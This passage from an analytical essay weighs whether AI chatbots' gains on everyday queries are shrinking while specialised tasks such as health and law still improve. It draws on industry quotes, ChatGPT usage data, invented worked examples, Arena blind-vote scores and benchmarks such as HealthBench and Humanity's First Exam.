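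That same month, companies seemed less eager for more intelligent models than Altman had suggested. The Next Web (2026), citing CNBC, reported that many now bought the cheapest model that met their quality standard, because their bills ran to millions of dollars a month. So businesses, like consumers, can find that a model is already intelligent enough for the task at hand. Whether it is may depend on how hard the task is rather than on whether the model is used at home or at work.

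Altman had shifted his emphasis by August 2026. He told the podcaster David Senra that people "keep wanting to use their tools in the same way", and concluded that the industry had been too ambitious about how soon AI would transform the economy. TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026), which reported the interview, called his explanation debatable. His explanation is about people's habits and doesn't depend on whether the models have improved.

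OpenAI had another disappointing launch in the autumn, when early testers criticised GPT-6.2. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that partly blamed the model's poor reception for flat revenue in October and November. This time the complaint was about GPT-6.2 rather than a lack of improvement in all models. One tester who "genuinely hated" parts of GPT-6.2 recommended an Anthropic model for coding instead, and new models from Google and Amazon were popular. The tester was judging GPT-6.2 as a programmer, so his verdict is weak evidence about everyday uses such as recipes.

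### Where Bosworth belongs

The table sorts the main speakers by what they claimed and adds what each stood to gain.

| Speaker | Date | Main claim | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus | August 2025 | The technology may be stalling: no giant leap, and scaling is not enough | Had predicted the disappointment, and writes a newsletter critical of the industry |
| Cal Newport | August 2025 | The technology may be stalling: post-training brings only small gains | Sells books on resisting digital distraction |
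| Garrison Lovely | August 2025 | There is no stall, but experts see most of the progress | Writes about the dangers of advanced AI, which a stall would make less urgent |
| Sam Altman | August 2025 | The chat format is saturated | Was defending GPT-5 and promoting its successor |
| Sam Altman | December 2025 | Consumers want something other than intelligence | Wanted to keep users through memory and sell intelligence to companies |
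| Andrew Bosworth | January 2026 | Everyday queries gain less, while specialised tasks and personalisation still gain a lot | Meta sells advertising and smart glasses to the public, and had no leading model |
| Andrej Karpathy | April 2026 | Everyday queries lag behind technical work | Listed only past employers on his X profile |
| Azeem Azhar | May 2026 | Many tasks don't need the best model | Publishes a newsletter on technology |
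| Max Weinbach | May 2026 | Users will still pay for more reliable answers | Works for a firm that analyses the technology industry |
| Colin Raffel | July 2026 | Better models may not be worth their cost for most uses | Favours research on smaller models |

Bosworth differs from Marcus and Newport because he saw large gains in specialised tasks. His remark is closest to Altman's in August, but it is milder and more precise. Altman said that models would hardly improve at chat, while The Decoder reports Bosworth as saying only that the improvements were getting smaller. Altman's claim also applied to chat as a format, whereas Bosworth's applied to a kind of question. A patient who describes symptoms to a chatbot is chatting, so the answers should have little room to improve on Altman's account but should still be improving a lot on Bosworth's.

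Bosworth also shared part of Altman's December position. He counted personalisation among the areas with significant gains, and Altman thought consumers wanted an assistant that knew them rather than one with more IQ. Both men led companies that could profit from collecting the necessary personal data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between disinterested observers.

Self-interest is a less likely explanation for their agreement on everyday queries, because Karpathy and Lovely had no chatbot or glasses to sell and reached similar conclusions. But Karpathy listed "advice" among the slow areas and programming, mathematics and research among the fast ones, whereas Bosworth's examples of fast progress were law and health, where ordinary people mostly want advice.

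## Why can a better model look the same to an everyday user?

A new model can cut errors by as large a proportion as the one before it and still seem little better to someone who asks for recipes, because most of the answers were already good. The same ceiling effect complicated the comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5 on knowledge and coding tests. If it applies to everyday queries too, Bosworth could be right about the shrinking gains even though the technology has not slowed down. Users can also miss progress because releases are frequent and errors go unnoticed.

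### Three invented models

Suppose a company releases three models in a row: A, B and C. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday queries answered well | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Specialised tasks done well | 20% | 45% | 75% |
| Overall success if 95% of requests are everyday and 5% specialised | 86.5% | 94.4% | 97.8% |
| Overall success if half of requests are everyday and half specialised | 55% | 71% | 87% |
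| Failures for someone with ten everyday queries a day | One a day | About one in three days | One in ten days |

On everyday queries, B scores 7 points higher than A, but C scores only 2 points higher than B. On specialised tasks, B scores 25 points higher than A, and C scores 30 points higher than B. Bosworth reportedly described this pattern, in which everyday gains shrink while specialised gains stay large.

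Measured by the share of failures removed, everyday progress is nearly constant. Out of 100 everyday queries, A fails on 10, B on 3 and C on 1, so failures fall by 70% and then by 67%. On specialised tasks they fall more slowly, by 31% and then by 55%. The everyday gains shrink, from 7 queries to 2, only because so few failures are left to remove.

Still, the user's impression is partly right. A person who makes ten everyday queries a day avoids 21 failures in a 30-day month by switching from A to B, but only 6 by switching from B to C. If each failure causes a minute of annoyance, the switch to C is worth less than the switch to B. It would be worth more only if the errors C avoids were unusually harmful, such as a recipe that ignores a nut allergy.

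The mix of requests also affects how much improvement a user sees. For someone whose requests are 95% everyday, overall success rises by 7.9 points with the first upgrade and 3.4 with the second. For someone whose requests are half specialised, such as a lawyer who also asks for dinner ideas, it rises by 16 points with each upgrade. These two people could use the same three models and disagree about whether AI progress was slowing down.

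A short trial makes the difference even harder to see. If failures occur at random, a person who gives B and C ten everyday queries each on their release days has a two-in-three chance of seeing no failures from either model.

### What people ask

How much the ceiling effect matters depends on what people ask. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues at OpenAI, Duke University and Harvard studied a random sample of messages from ChatGPT's free and paid consumer plans in *How People Use ChatGPT* (National Bureau of Economic Research, September 2025). The sample contained 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. No researcher read the messages; a language model sorted each one by topic, by whether it seemed related to work, and by whether the user was asking something, wanted something done or was just expressing a thought.

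Practical guidance made up 28.3% of ChatGPT messages, writing 28.1% and seeking information 21.3%. Computer programming, which many benchmarks test, made up only 4.2%. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, classifies 49% of messages as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing.

Chatterji and colleagues reported that by July 2025, 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week, or just under four each per day. The hypothetical user with ten queries a day is therefore a heavy user. At four queries a day, Model B would fail about once in eight days and Model C about once in 25, so many people would need weeks to notice that C was better.

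OpenAI has since extended the study into a public dataset, OpenAI Signals. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the version of 26 October 2026, which covers a million messages a month from adults, up to September 2026. A language model sorted the messages using the same instructions as in 2025. The shares in the table below come from Rijo, except the figure for seeking information, which comes from *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026). The examples come from OpenAI's guide to the dataset. The last row is the remainder.

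| Topic | Examples | Share of messages, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | How-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health and fitness | 28.1% |
| Writing | Editing, personal messages, translation, summaries, fiction | 21.4% |
| Seeking information | Facts, things to buy, recipes | About one in five |
| Multimedia | Making or analysing images | 8.8% |
| Technical help | Programming, calculation, data analysis | 4.6% |
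| Self-expression and everything else | Small talk, personal reflection, role play, unclear requests | About one in six |

In OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), technical help has fallen from 13.5% of messages to 4.6% since July 2024, and work-related requests have fallen from 51.6% to 32.2%. That shift toward everyday chats would leave less room for visible improvement. But the data leave out business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, so they probably understate technical use. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) says coding agents were probably drawing technical work away from the chatbot. If so, people are still making hard requests but seeing the large gains in another product.

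The new figures do not exactly match those in the 2025 study because OpenAI enlarged the sample and restated earlier months, as Rijo explained in a second article, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*. The study put non-work messages above 70% by June 2025, and the new series puts them at 67.8% in September 2026. This difference does not show that people had returned to using ChatGPT for work.

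Sorting queries by these topics doesn't separate everyday queries from specialised tasks, because each topic contains both. Practical guidance includes skincare tips and help understanding worrying symptoms, and tutoring can cover long division or quantum mechanics.

Data from outside OpenAI suggest that ordinary people often ask about the two fields Bosworth named. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from adults, drawn from a year of conversations shared by 73,852 people in the United States. About 10% were mainly about health. Another 7.8% involved politics, government or law, and just over half of those concerned the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. Health and personal legal or official matters may therefore make up about one conversation in seven.

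If 15% of requests counted as specialised, overall success in the invented example would rise from 79.5% to 89.2% and then to 95.4%. The gains would slow much less than with 5%, from 9.7 points to 6.2. But many questions about health or tax are simple, so 15% is probably too high for these two fields. The panel also consisted of volunteers, who may not be typical.

Automatic sorting also adds some uncertainty. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* notes that the 2025 study checked its classifiers against human judgement on only 149 conversations. The human judges agreed with each other only moderately on topics, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Shayne Longpre, who co-led a project to pool conversations from several sources, says in MIT Media Lab's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that "no single company report tells the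 whole story". These are good reasons to distrust small differences between topics, but they don't overturn the main finding that most people use ChatGPT far more for advice, information and writing than for programming.

### Many small releases

A company can also spread one large improvement across many small releases. *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, an August 2025 article in the newsletter Interconnects, argued that progress on tests had felt slow "because model releases are so frequent and each individual step is smaller". The steps still added up to a big change.

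Suppose that the company in the example had got from A to B through seven monthly updates, each worth one point on everyday queries. After each update, someone with ten queries a day would have one failure fewer every ten days, which hardly anyone would notice. But someone who gave up on the chatbot before the first update and came back after the last would find that it now failed once in three days instead of every day. (This assumes that the person's plan includes the new model.)

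ChatGPT's history between GPT-4 and GPT-5 fits this account, since voice, images and reasoning reached users separately. Comparing GPT-4 directly with GPT-5, as Bosworth reportedly did, should avoid the problem, but only for someone who remembers how GPT-4 behaved in 2023. Interconnects offered no data on what users notice. It predicted that 99% of ChatGPT users would be very happy with GPT-5, but many complained soon afterward.

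Frequent releases only weakly explain the contrast Bosworth drew. They also divide progress on specialised tasks into small steps, yet programmers still noticed large gains.

### Errors that users miss

Users can be impressed only by improvements they notice. Suppose a person notices only one in five everyday errors. If models A, B and C succeed 90%, 97% and 99% of the time, they will seem to that person to succeed 98%, 99.4% and 99.8% of the time. The 7-point gain from A to B will look like 1.4 points, and the 2-point gain from B to C will look like 0.4. An everyday user could therefore believe that chatbots had no room left to improve long before that was true.

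Several studies suggest that people miss errors in well-written answers. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes three rounds of tests in which evaluators became worse at recognising errors as the answers became more fluent and plausible. In an experiment, Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that the more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

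*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measured how often a model was wrong when it used confident wording, and how often people chose to rely on such wording instead of looking the answer up. It multiplied the two rates to estimate the risk of misplaced trust. The risk was high for every model tested, and nearly 1.6 times as high for Japanese answers as for English ones.

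People could find more errors by checking answers, and many say they do. In the survey behind *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68% of participants said they always verified factual content, and only 8.5% said they rarely verified anything. But in the Rutgers University panel, people asked for evidence in only 0.22% of political conversations and cited an outside source in only 0.36%. The two results are not directly comparable, because the chats don't show whether someone checked a fact in another browser tab. People may also overstate how often they check. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), which also relied on a survey, concluded that people did not verify answers consistently.

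According to *The Decision to Verify* (2026), whether people check a chatbot's answers depends mainly on their own habits, and those who trust chatbots check less. Knowing more about chatbots did not make participants check more often, but it helped them reach the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. So the most trusting users are probably the least likely to notice that a new model makes fewer mistakes, because they rarely caught the old model's mistakes.

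Missed errors can also make progress look larger than it is. If a new model is wrong as often as the old one but writes more fluently, users may catch fewer mistakes and decide that it has improved. Blind comparisons, which hide which model wrote each answer, have the same weakness because voters may still not know whether an answer is correct.

Measures of satisfaction don't solve the problem either. Search Engine Journal reports that in the 2025 ChatGPT study, good interactions outnumbered bad ones by 4.45 to 1 when users were asking something and by 2.76 to 1 when they wanted something done. But human judges of the same kind of interaction hardly agreed about quality, scoring only 0.13 on the agreement scale. Users can also be happy with a wrong answer.

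Chatbots are still far from perfect on some ordinary facts. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reported on a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides in which leading chatbots got basic information wrong at rates as high as 48%. Local election details may be harder than most facts, but a voter would probably consider such a question simple and would have little reason to doubt the answer.

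### Everyday requests can change

Because of the ceiling effect, steady progress could look like a slowdown, but a real slowdown could look the same. Suppose Model A's successor had answered only 92% of everyday queries well. The user would have had two fewer failures per 100 queries, the same gain as from B to C, but the successor would have removed only a fifth of A's errors, while C removed two-thirds of B's. Telling steady progress from a real slowdown requires error rates on real queries.

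The worked example also treats everyday queries as a fixed list, but people start asking for new things once models can do them. Images and other media made up 2.0% of ChatGPT requests in July 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, and the share reached 7.8% that quarter, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). By September it was 8.8%. The share was already rising before April, so the new version does not explain all of the increase, but making pictures has become an everyday request.

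Individual users also branch out. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because OpenAI counted every kind of task a person had ever tried, a total that cannot fall.

Users may not notice that a model has improved if they also start making more ambitious requests. The person whose requests are 95% everyday gets a good result 94.4% of the time with Model B. If Model C encourages that person to make 20% of their requests specialised, their overall success rate would be 94.2%. The chatbot would seem no better, even though it would now complete 15 specialised tasks in every 100 requests, compared with about 2 before.

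It is less clear whether people are moving on to harder requests. OpenAI reported that, within work use on consumer plans, more specialised tasks became more popular in early 2026. But work has become a smaller share of all requests since 2024. A new kind of request, such as a picture for a birthday card, also need not be difficult for the user or the model.

Whether Bosworth's remark holds depends on what counts as an everyday query. On a fixed list of recipes and quick facts, the gains must eventually shrink. But if everyday queries are whatever most people ask this year, the gains need not shrink, because a new ability that becomes popular can add requests with plenty of room for improvement.

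## Have gains on everyday questions become smaller?

Blind votes suggest that gains on everyday questions have become smaller. People comparing successive 2026 versions of several leading models have split almost evenly between old and new. Benchmarks of hard problems show no slowdown, but they contain few questions that most people would ask a chatbot. On tests of easy questions, a good model has little room to improve on a single try, but much more room to improve at answering correctly every time.

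### The two steps on benchmarks

Epoch AI compared the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. For each step, it chose benchmarks that researchers cited widely at the time, especially ones the earlier model had struggled with, and measured the gain in percentage points. It found large improvements both times.

Epoch AI had to use harder benchmarks for the second step. Before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI's o3 had already scored 93% on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, and o4-mini had scored 99% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The harder benchmarks included GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions), the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark called MATH, and mock versions of the AIME, an American mathematics contest. Epoch AI couldn't find scores on these three for the GPT-4 of March 2023, so it used later versions from June 2023 and April 2024. These were probably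 better than the original, so the full gain was probably larger than the one Epoch AI counted.

Lovely's article in Obsolete has similar examples. GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, while GPT-5 solved 65%. On a composite of leading benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 69.

Epoch AI also cited the METR estimates of task length that Lovely used. It reported that the estimated length grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and judged both increases consistent with the long-term trend.

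These results can't settle a claim about everyday queries. If researchers pick tests that the last model failed, the next model always has room for a large gain, and the subject matter gets harder every time. A model could go from 10% to 90% in competition mathematics and still write the same recipe as before. Epoch AI also acknowledged that it counted raw percentage points, even though going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder than going from 50% to 55%. This weakness matters a great deal for everyday queries because models start near the top.

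Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into one index, and it found that the best score on the index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Reasoning models seem to account for most of the speedup. Epoch AI calculated that since the first ones appeared in September 2024, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

That difference could explain part of what Bosworth observed, since GPT-5 answers most questions with its quick model. If quick models improve less than half as fast, people with simple questions see slower progress even as the index rises faster. But the index is built from benchmarks, so it may not reflect how fast quick models are improving at everyday requests such as recipes.

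### How blind votes become scores

Arena, as LMArena now calls itself, comes closer to everyday use, because visitors type their own prompts before they vote. The site gives every model a score, chosen so that the scores together predict the blind votes as well as possible. Statisticians call this a Bradley-Terry model. If model A has the score R_A and model B has the score R_B, the chance that A wins a vote is

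P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

How often one model beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. With equal scores, each model wins half the time. A lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of votes, 100 points about 64%, and 200 points about 76%.

To translate these gaps into shares of prompts, suppose that two models answer most prompts equally well, so votes on those split evenly, and that the better model wins every vote on the rest. A model that wins 64% of all votes would then be better on 28% of prompts. A model with a 5-point lead would be better on about one prompt in 70.

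Arena's scores have no maximum, but the gap between two good models can still shrink to nothing. If both give a usable recipe, for example, voters choose by taste. The gap would therefore be tiny if models had nearly mastered the prompts, but also if both models made the same mistakes or voters could not spot the difference.

### General and expert prompts

In November 2025 Arena launched a separate ranking for expert prompts, which make up only 5.5% of the total. It selects prompts that are specific and require deep reasoning, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

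A month later, LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared models' performance on general and expert prompts. It covered 139 models with scores of at least 1,300 (42 reasoning models and 97 non-reasoning models) and adjusted the scores for answer style. For each model, it subtracted the general score from the expert score. A positive result means the model did better on expert prompts than its general score would suggest.

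The clearest contrast was between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1. They practically tied on general prompts, where Grok led by 5 points (1,465 to 1,460). On expert prompts, Opus led by 105 points (1,545 to 1,440), enough to win about 65% of votes. In the simplified example, these leads would mean that Opus was better on 29% of expert prompts and Grok on just over 1% of general ones.

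Across all 139 models, the median reasoning model scored 15 points higher on expert prompts than on general ones, while the median non-reasoning model scored 9 points lower on expert prompts. Reasoning, the main technical advance since 2024, has thus helped more with hard prompts than with ordinary ones.

The study also allows a rough comparison of OpenAI's model generations. GPT-5 models and the o3 and o4 reasoning models scored 14 to 35 points higher on expert prompts than on general ones, while models in the GPT-4 family scored 13 to 39 points lower. Any of the newer models' lead over any of the older ones is therefore 27 to 74 points larger on expert prompts. Bosworth described the same pattern for nearly the same models.

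Other companies' models moved the opposite way. Grok 4's expert standing was 22 points above its general standing, but its successor Grok 4.1's was 25 points below, so the update improved Grok's general standing by 47 points more than its expert standing. Gemini 3 Pro also had a smaller expert advantage than the Gemini 2.5 models. So new models don't always gain most on specialised tasks. Where they gain most may depend on what the company was trying to improve, as Karpathy argued.

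LMArena had just launched the expert ranking and wanted to show it was useful, so it had a reason to highlight an extreme pair. It attributed the wider gaps to experts' higher standards. If that is right, the gaps on general prompts are small partly because the voters are easier to please, and the answers may differ more than the votes reflect.

General prompts include mathematics and programming as well as everyday questions, and Arena classes about a third of all its prompts as hard. The gaps might be even smaller on everyday questions alone, such as requests for recipes and quick facts.

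### Successive models in 2026

Arena's (2026) general leaderboard of 22 November 2026 covers 427 models and is based on 9.2 million votes. The table compares later models with earlier ones from the same company. The last column is calculated with the formula.

| Earlier model (score) | Later model (score) | Change | Expected share of votes for the later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (1,503) | Claude Opus 4.7 (1,501) | −2 | 49.7% |
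| Claude Opus 4.7 (1,501) | Claude Opus 5.5 (1,507) | +6 | 50.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 (1,504) | Claude Fable 5.2 (1,502) | −2 | 49.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (1,493) | Muse Spark 1.3 (1,498) | +5 | 50.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (1,498) | Muse Wonder (1,512) | +14 | 52.0% |

Arena added Claude Opus 4.6 to its leaderboard in February 2026 and Opus 5.5 more than seven months later, in September. Voters would be expected to choose Opus 5.5 over Opus 4.6 506 times in 1,000, a difference so small that it may be due to chance. Opus 4.6 was still seventh, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which Arena added between those dates, did not make the top 15.

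Google did better. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, ranks 24th, and Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first with 1,527 points. The 15th-ranked model has 1,493 points, so Carbon leads Gemini 3 Pro by at least 34, enough to win about 55% of votes between the two. So voters can still notice the improvement in a newer model, at least when the versions are about a year apart.

### Did voters prefer GPT-5 to GPT-4?

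Arena's leaderboard also includes both of the models in Bosworth's example, although it gives only ranks for most older models.

| OpenAI model | Release | Rank, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 307 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 236 |
| ChatGPT-4o, updated version | March 2025 | 101 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning setting | August 2025 | 113 |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning setting | November 2025 | 79 |
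| GPT-5.2, high reasoning setting | December 2025 | 108 |

Ranks don't show how far apart two models are, but the scores of nearby models give a rough idea. In an earlier list from 2026, Arena gave 1,317 points to a small OpenAI model that now ranks 278th and 1,280 to a Google-based model that now ranks 314th, so GPT-4's score is probably between those. A small Alibaba model that now ranks 198th had 1,382 points, so GPT-5 should have more. Scores shifted by up to 7 points between the two lists, but GPT-5 probably still leads GPT-4 by at least 60 points and would win at least 58% or 59% of votes between the two.

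The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was easy to see in ordinary chat, and far larger than any in the table of 2026 models. But ChatGPT users had already received it by the time GPT-5 came out. The updated GPT-4o of March 2025 ranks slightly above GPT-5, so people who switched from it to GPT-5 in August 2025 may have seen no improvement, or even a small decline. GPT-5.1 then ranked higher than GPT-5, but GPT-5.2 ranked lower than GPT-5.1.

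This supports the idea that everyday gains shrank at OpenAI after early 2025. It doesn't show that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was smaller than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranks 346th or 356th, depending on the version, but without its score, the rank doesn't show how far it was behind GPT-4.

### What voters reward

People who vote on Arena chose to visit a site for comparing AI models, so they probably know more about chatbots than most people do. They may also type prompts meant to trip up a model instead of asking what they want to know.

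They also respond to style, as they did with Meta's customised version of Llama 4 Maverick. Statistical corrections can adjust for length and formatting, but not easily for charm. GPT-5's colder tone alone could explain why the updated GPT-4o ranks above it.

The mix of prompts has also changed. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it turns into comparisons of two models partway through. Arena says these chats involve longer and harder requests and more programming. It had to correct the votes for two biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company that had supplied the earlier answers. Harder prompts should make newer models stand out more, so this change is unlikely to explain why the gaps in 2026 are so small.

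Voters can also prefer a wrong answer to a right one because the wrong one reads better. In November 2026, no OpenAI model was among Arena's top 15, although GPT-6 Astra had been on the leaderboard since September. In the same month, OpenAI's models took the first two places in a test of whether models get easy questions right.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

That test is Humanity's First Exam, from Google. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) argues that most benchmarks measure the hardest thing a model can do and ignore how often it fails at simple things.

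The researchers used popular social-media posts mocking chatbots' mistakes to draw up a list of basic skills, such as counting objects, following instructions and doing simple sums. They then wrote new questions for each skill. A question had to be easy to explain and solvable with common sense, and a wrong answer had to look absurd. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

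They kept a question only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. The final exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each consisting of four closely related versions. Kelly and colleagues scored 18 models in several ways:

- On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly.
- When one success in repeated tries was enough, the same five scored 100%.
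- When a model had to answer a whole family correctly every time, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest for consistency, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Google has little reason to exaggerate its rival's lead, so the ranking is more believable.

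A perfect model could beat the best five models by only 2 to 4 points on a single try, so someone who asked each model one easy question would almost never see the difference. On consistency, it would beat them by about 14 points on average, and even GPT-6.2 Astra by nearly 8. People who repeatedly make the same kind of request are the most likely to notice that improvement. An example is a shopkeeper who photographs the shelves every evening and asks how many jars are left.

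The models can already answer these questions, since they all succeed at least once, but they don't do so every time. Making them consistent would be a real improvement for everyday users, though an undramatic one, because its only effect would be to eliminate errors.

Weaker models have much more room to improve. Among 12 representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including fast and cheap ones, consistency scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. A person whose chatbot runs on a weaker model could gain far more from an upgrade than the results of the top five suggest.

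These figures don't give the error rate on real everyday queries. The researchers looked for questions that models get wrong, so failures on ordinary text questions are probably rarer. Images are also overrepresented. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, noted that 316 of the 544 questions (58%) come with an image. In ChatGPT, images and other media account for 8.8% of messages, and many of those ask the chatbot to make a picture, not to look at one.

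Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. Giving models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text, so this method, which led to much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming, may not fix these mistakes.

*HumanSightBench* (2026), a second test, showed even more room for improvement in visual perception. Models scored between 4.6% and 27.5% on counting, and at most 45.3% on recognising text in an image. Before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra, all eight models had failed 461 of the 2,876 items in each of three attempts. Asking about a photo is an ordinary use of a phone or Meta's glasses, so everyday users who do it could still see large gains.

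Models have less room to improve on text. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and verbal tricks, and answering them requires only a high-school education. Nine people averaged 83.7%. The benchmark's makers once claimed on its website that this beat every model, including the top scorer, Claude Fable, at 81.9%, but they have since crossed that claim out. Nine people are too few for a precise comparison, and many of the questions are trick questions that few users would ask. Still, if the best models can match people on trick questions, they should rarely get plain ones wrong.

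### Factual errors

An answer to an everyday question can be sensible and well written but contain a false date or price. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it reported that the model made up facts less often than the company's earlier models, both on public test questions and in real, anonymized ChatGPT conversations.

The second of those tests is relevant to everyday use because it drew on what people actually ask. It favored GPT-5, whereas Arena's voters rated GPT-5 slightly below the updated GPT-4o. Both results can be true if voters liked the older model's warmth and didn't check the facts. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and one comparison between generations cannot show whether the reductions are getting smaller.

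The model with the most correct answers does not always make the fewest errors. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in spring 2026, at 57%. When the scoring penalised confident mistakes and rewarded "I don't know" answers, GPT-5.5 fell to third, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. An everyday user who never checks answers would be safer with a model that answers "I don't know" instead of guessing, although it might seem less impressive.

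Error rates also depend heavily on the subject. Leading chatbots made many basic mistakes in the voter guides that Wilkins reported on, when the best models were answering nearly all of Google's easy questions correctly. But the review covered only one point in time, so it cannot show how quickly such answers are improving.

### A test that would settle it

To test Bosworth's remark directly, researchers would need to give the same random sample of real everyday queries to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5 and a leading model of late 2026. Fact-checkers would count the errors in each model's answers, and ordinary users would compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

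Four generations would give three steps to compare, and the error counts would help separate a real slowdown from a ceiling effect. The blind comparisons would show whether users could tell each generation from the next.

None of the measurements above does this. Epoch AI changed its tests between generations, Arena's voters don't have to check facts, and Humanity's First Exam covers only recent models. OpenAI, Google or Meta could run such a test with the queries they already have. For now, Arena's votes support a narrower claim than Bosworth's: people who compare leading chatbots blind have noticed little improvement between many recent versions, although GPT-5 was clearly better than the original GPT-4.

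## Are law, health and personalisation still improving quickly?

According to The Decoder, Bosworth still saw significant gains in law, health and personalisation. In health, models are still getting clearly better at answering doctors' questions. Progress in law is harder to establish, and no series of personalisation scores across several model generations has turned up.

### Marking health answers against doctors' criteria

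OpenAI's HealthBench tests how well a model replies in conversations about health. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 realistic conversations across 26 specialties and 49 languages. Each conversation has its own marking criteria, about 48,000 in all. The tested model writes the next reply, and a second model (GPT-4.1 in the original version) checks it against those criteria.

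In an invented example of the marking, a parent asks about a baby's fever. The doctors give 10 points for explaining when the baby needs urgent care and 5 for asking the baby's age, and take away 5 for suggesting an adult dose of medicine. A reply that explains when to seek urgent care, but doesn't ask the baby's age or suggest an adult dose, earns 10 of the 15 available points, or 67%.

By the time OpenAI released the test in 2025, the leading models had doubled their average score within a year, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). But their worst-case performance was a third lower than their average, and they did not reliably handle emergencies or ask for missing information.

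OpenAI has since added a harder test, HealthBench Professional, with 525 cases in which clinicians ask the questions, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and cover three of its models released within a few months of each other. HealthBench Hard is a difficult subset of the original test, and HealthBench Consensus keeps only the criteria that several doctors confirmed.

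| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

On clinicians' questions, the score rose by 12.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. Longer answers can't explain the rise, because the average answer shrank from 3,818 characters to 3,185 and OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000.

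On the original HealthBench, which is not limited to clinicians' questions, the score rose by only 1.8 points. OpenAI believes this test is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, above which differences in score mostly reflect noise in the marking. That may be right, but the combination of large gains on experts' health questions and small gains on a broader mix looks a lot like the pattern Bosworth described, even though he named health as an exception.

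GPT-6 Astra's score of 64.7 comes from a deliberately difficult test, so it doesn't mean that the model gives doctors bad answers a third of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the cases came from doctors trying to expose weaknesses, and that OpenAI included the hardest conversations 3.5 times as often as they would otherwise have appeared. Doctors who wrote their own answers, with unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7, and GPT-5.4 had already beaten them with 48.1.

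OpenAI wrote the test and also sells the models that top it, so the results should be treated with caution. Its figures for rivals give less support to the idea of steady progress. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, lists a score of 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 58.1 for the newer Fable 5.1. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI used an answer from another Anthropic model when Fable 5.1 refused a question.

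### From benchmarks to patients

HealthBench gives the model a prewritten conversation, but real patients have to decide what to mention and often leave out something important.

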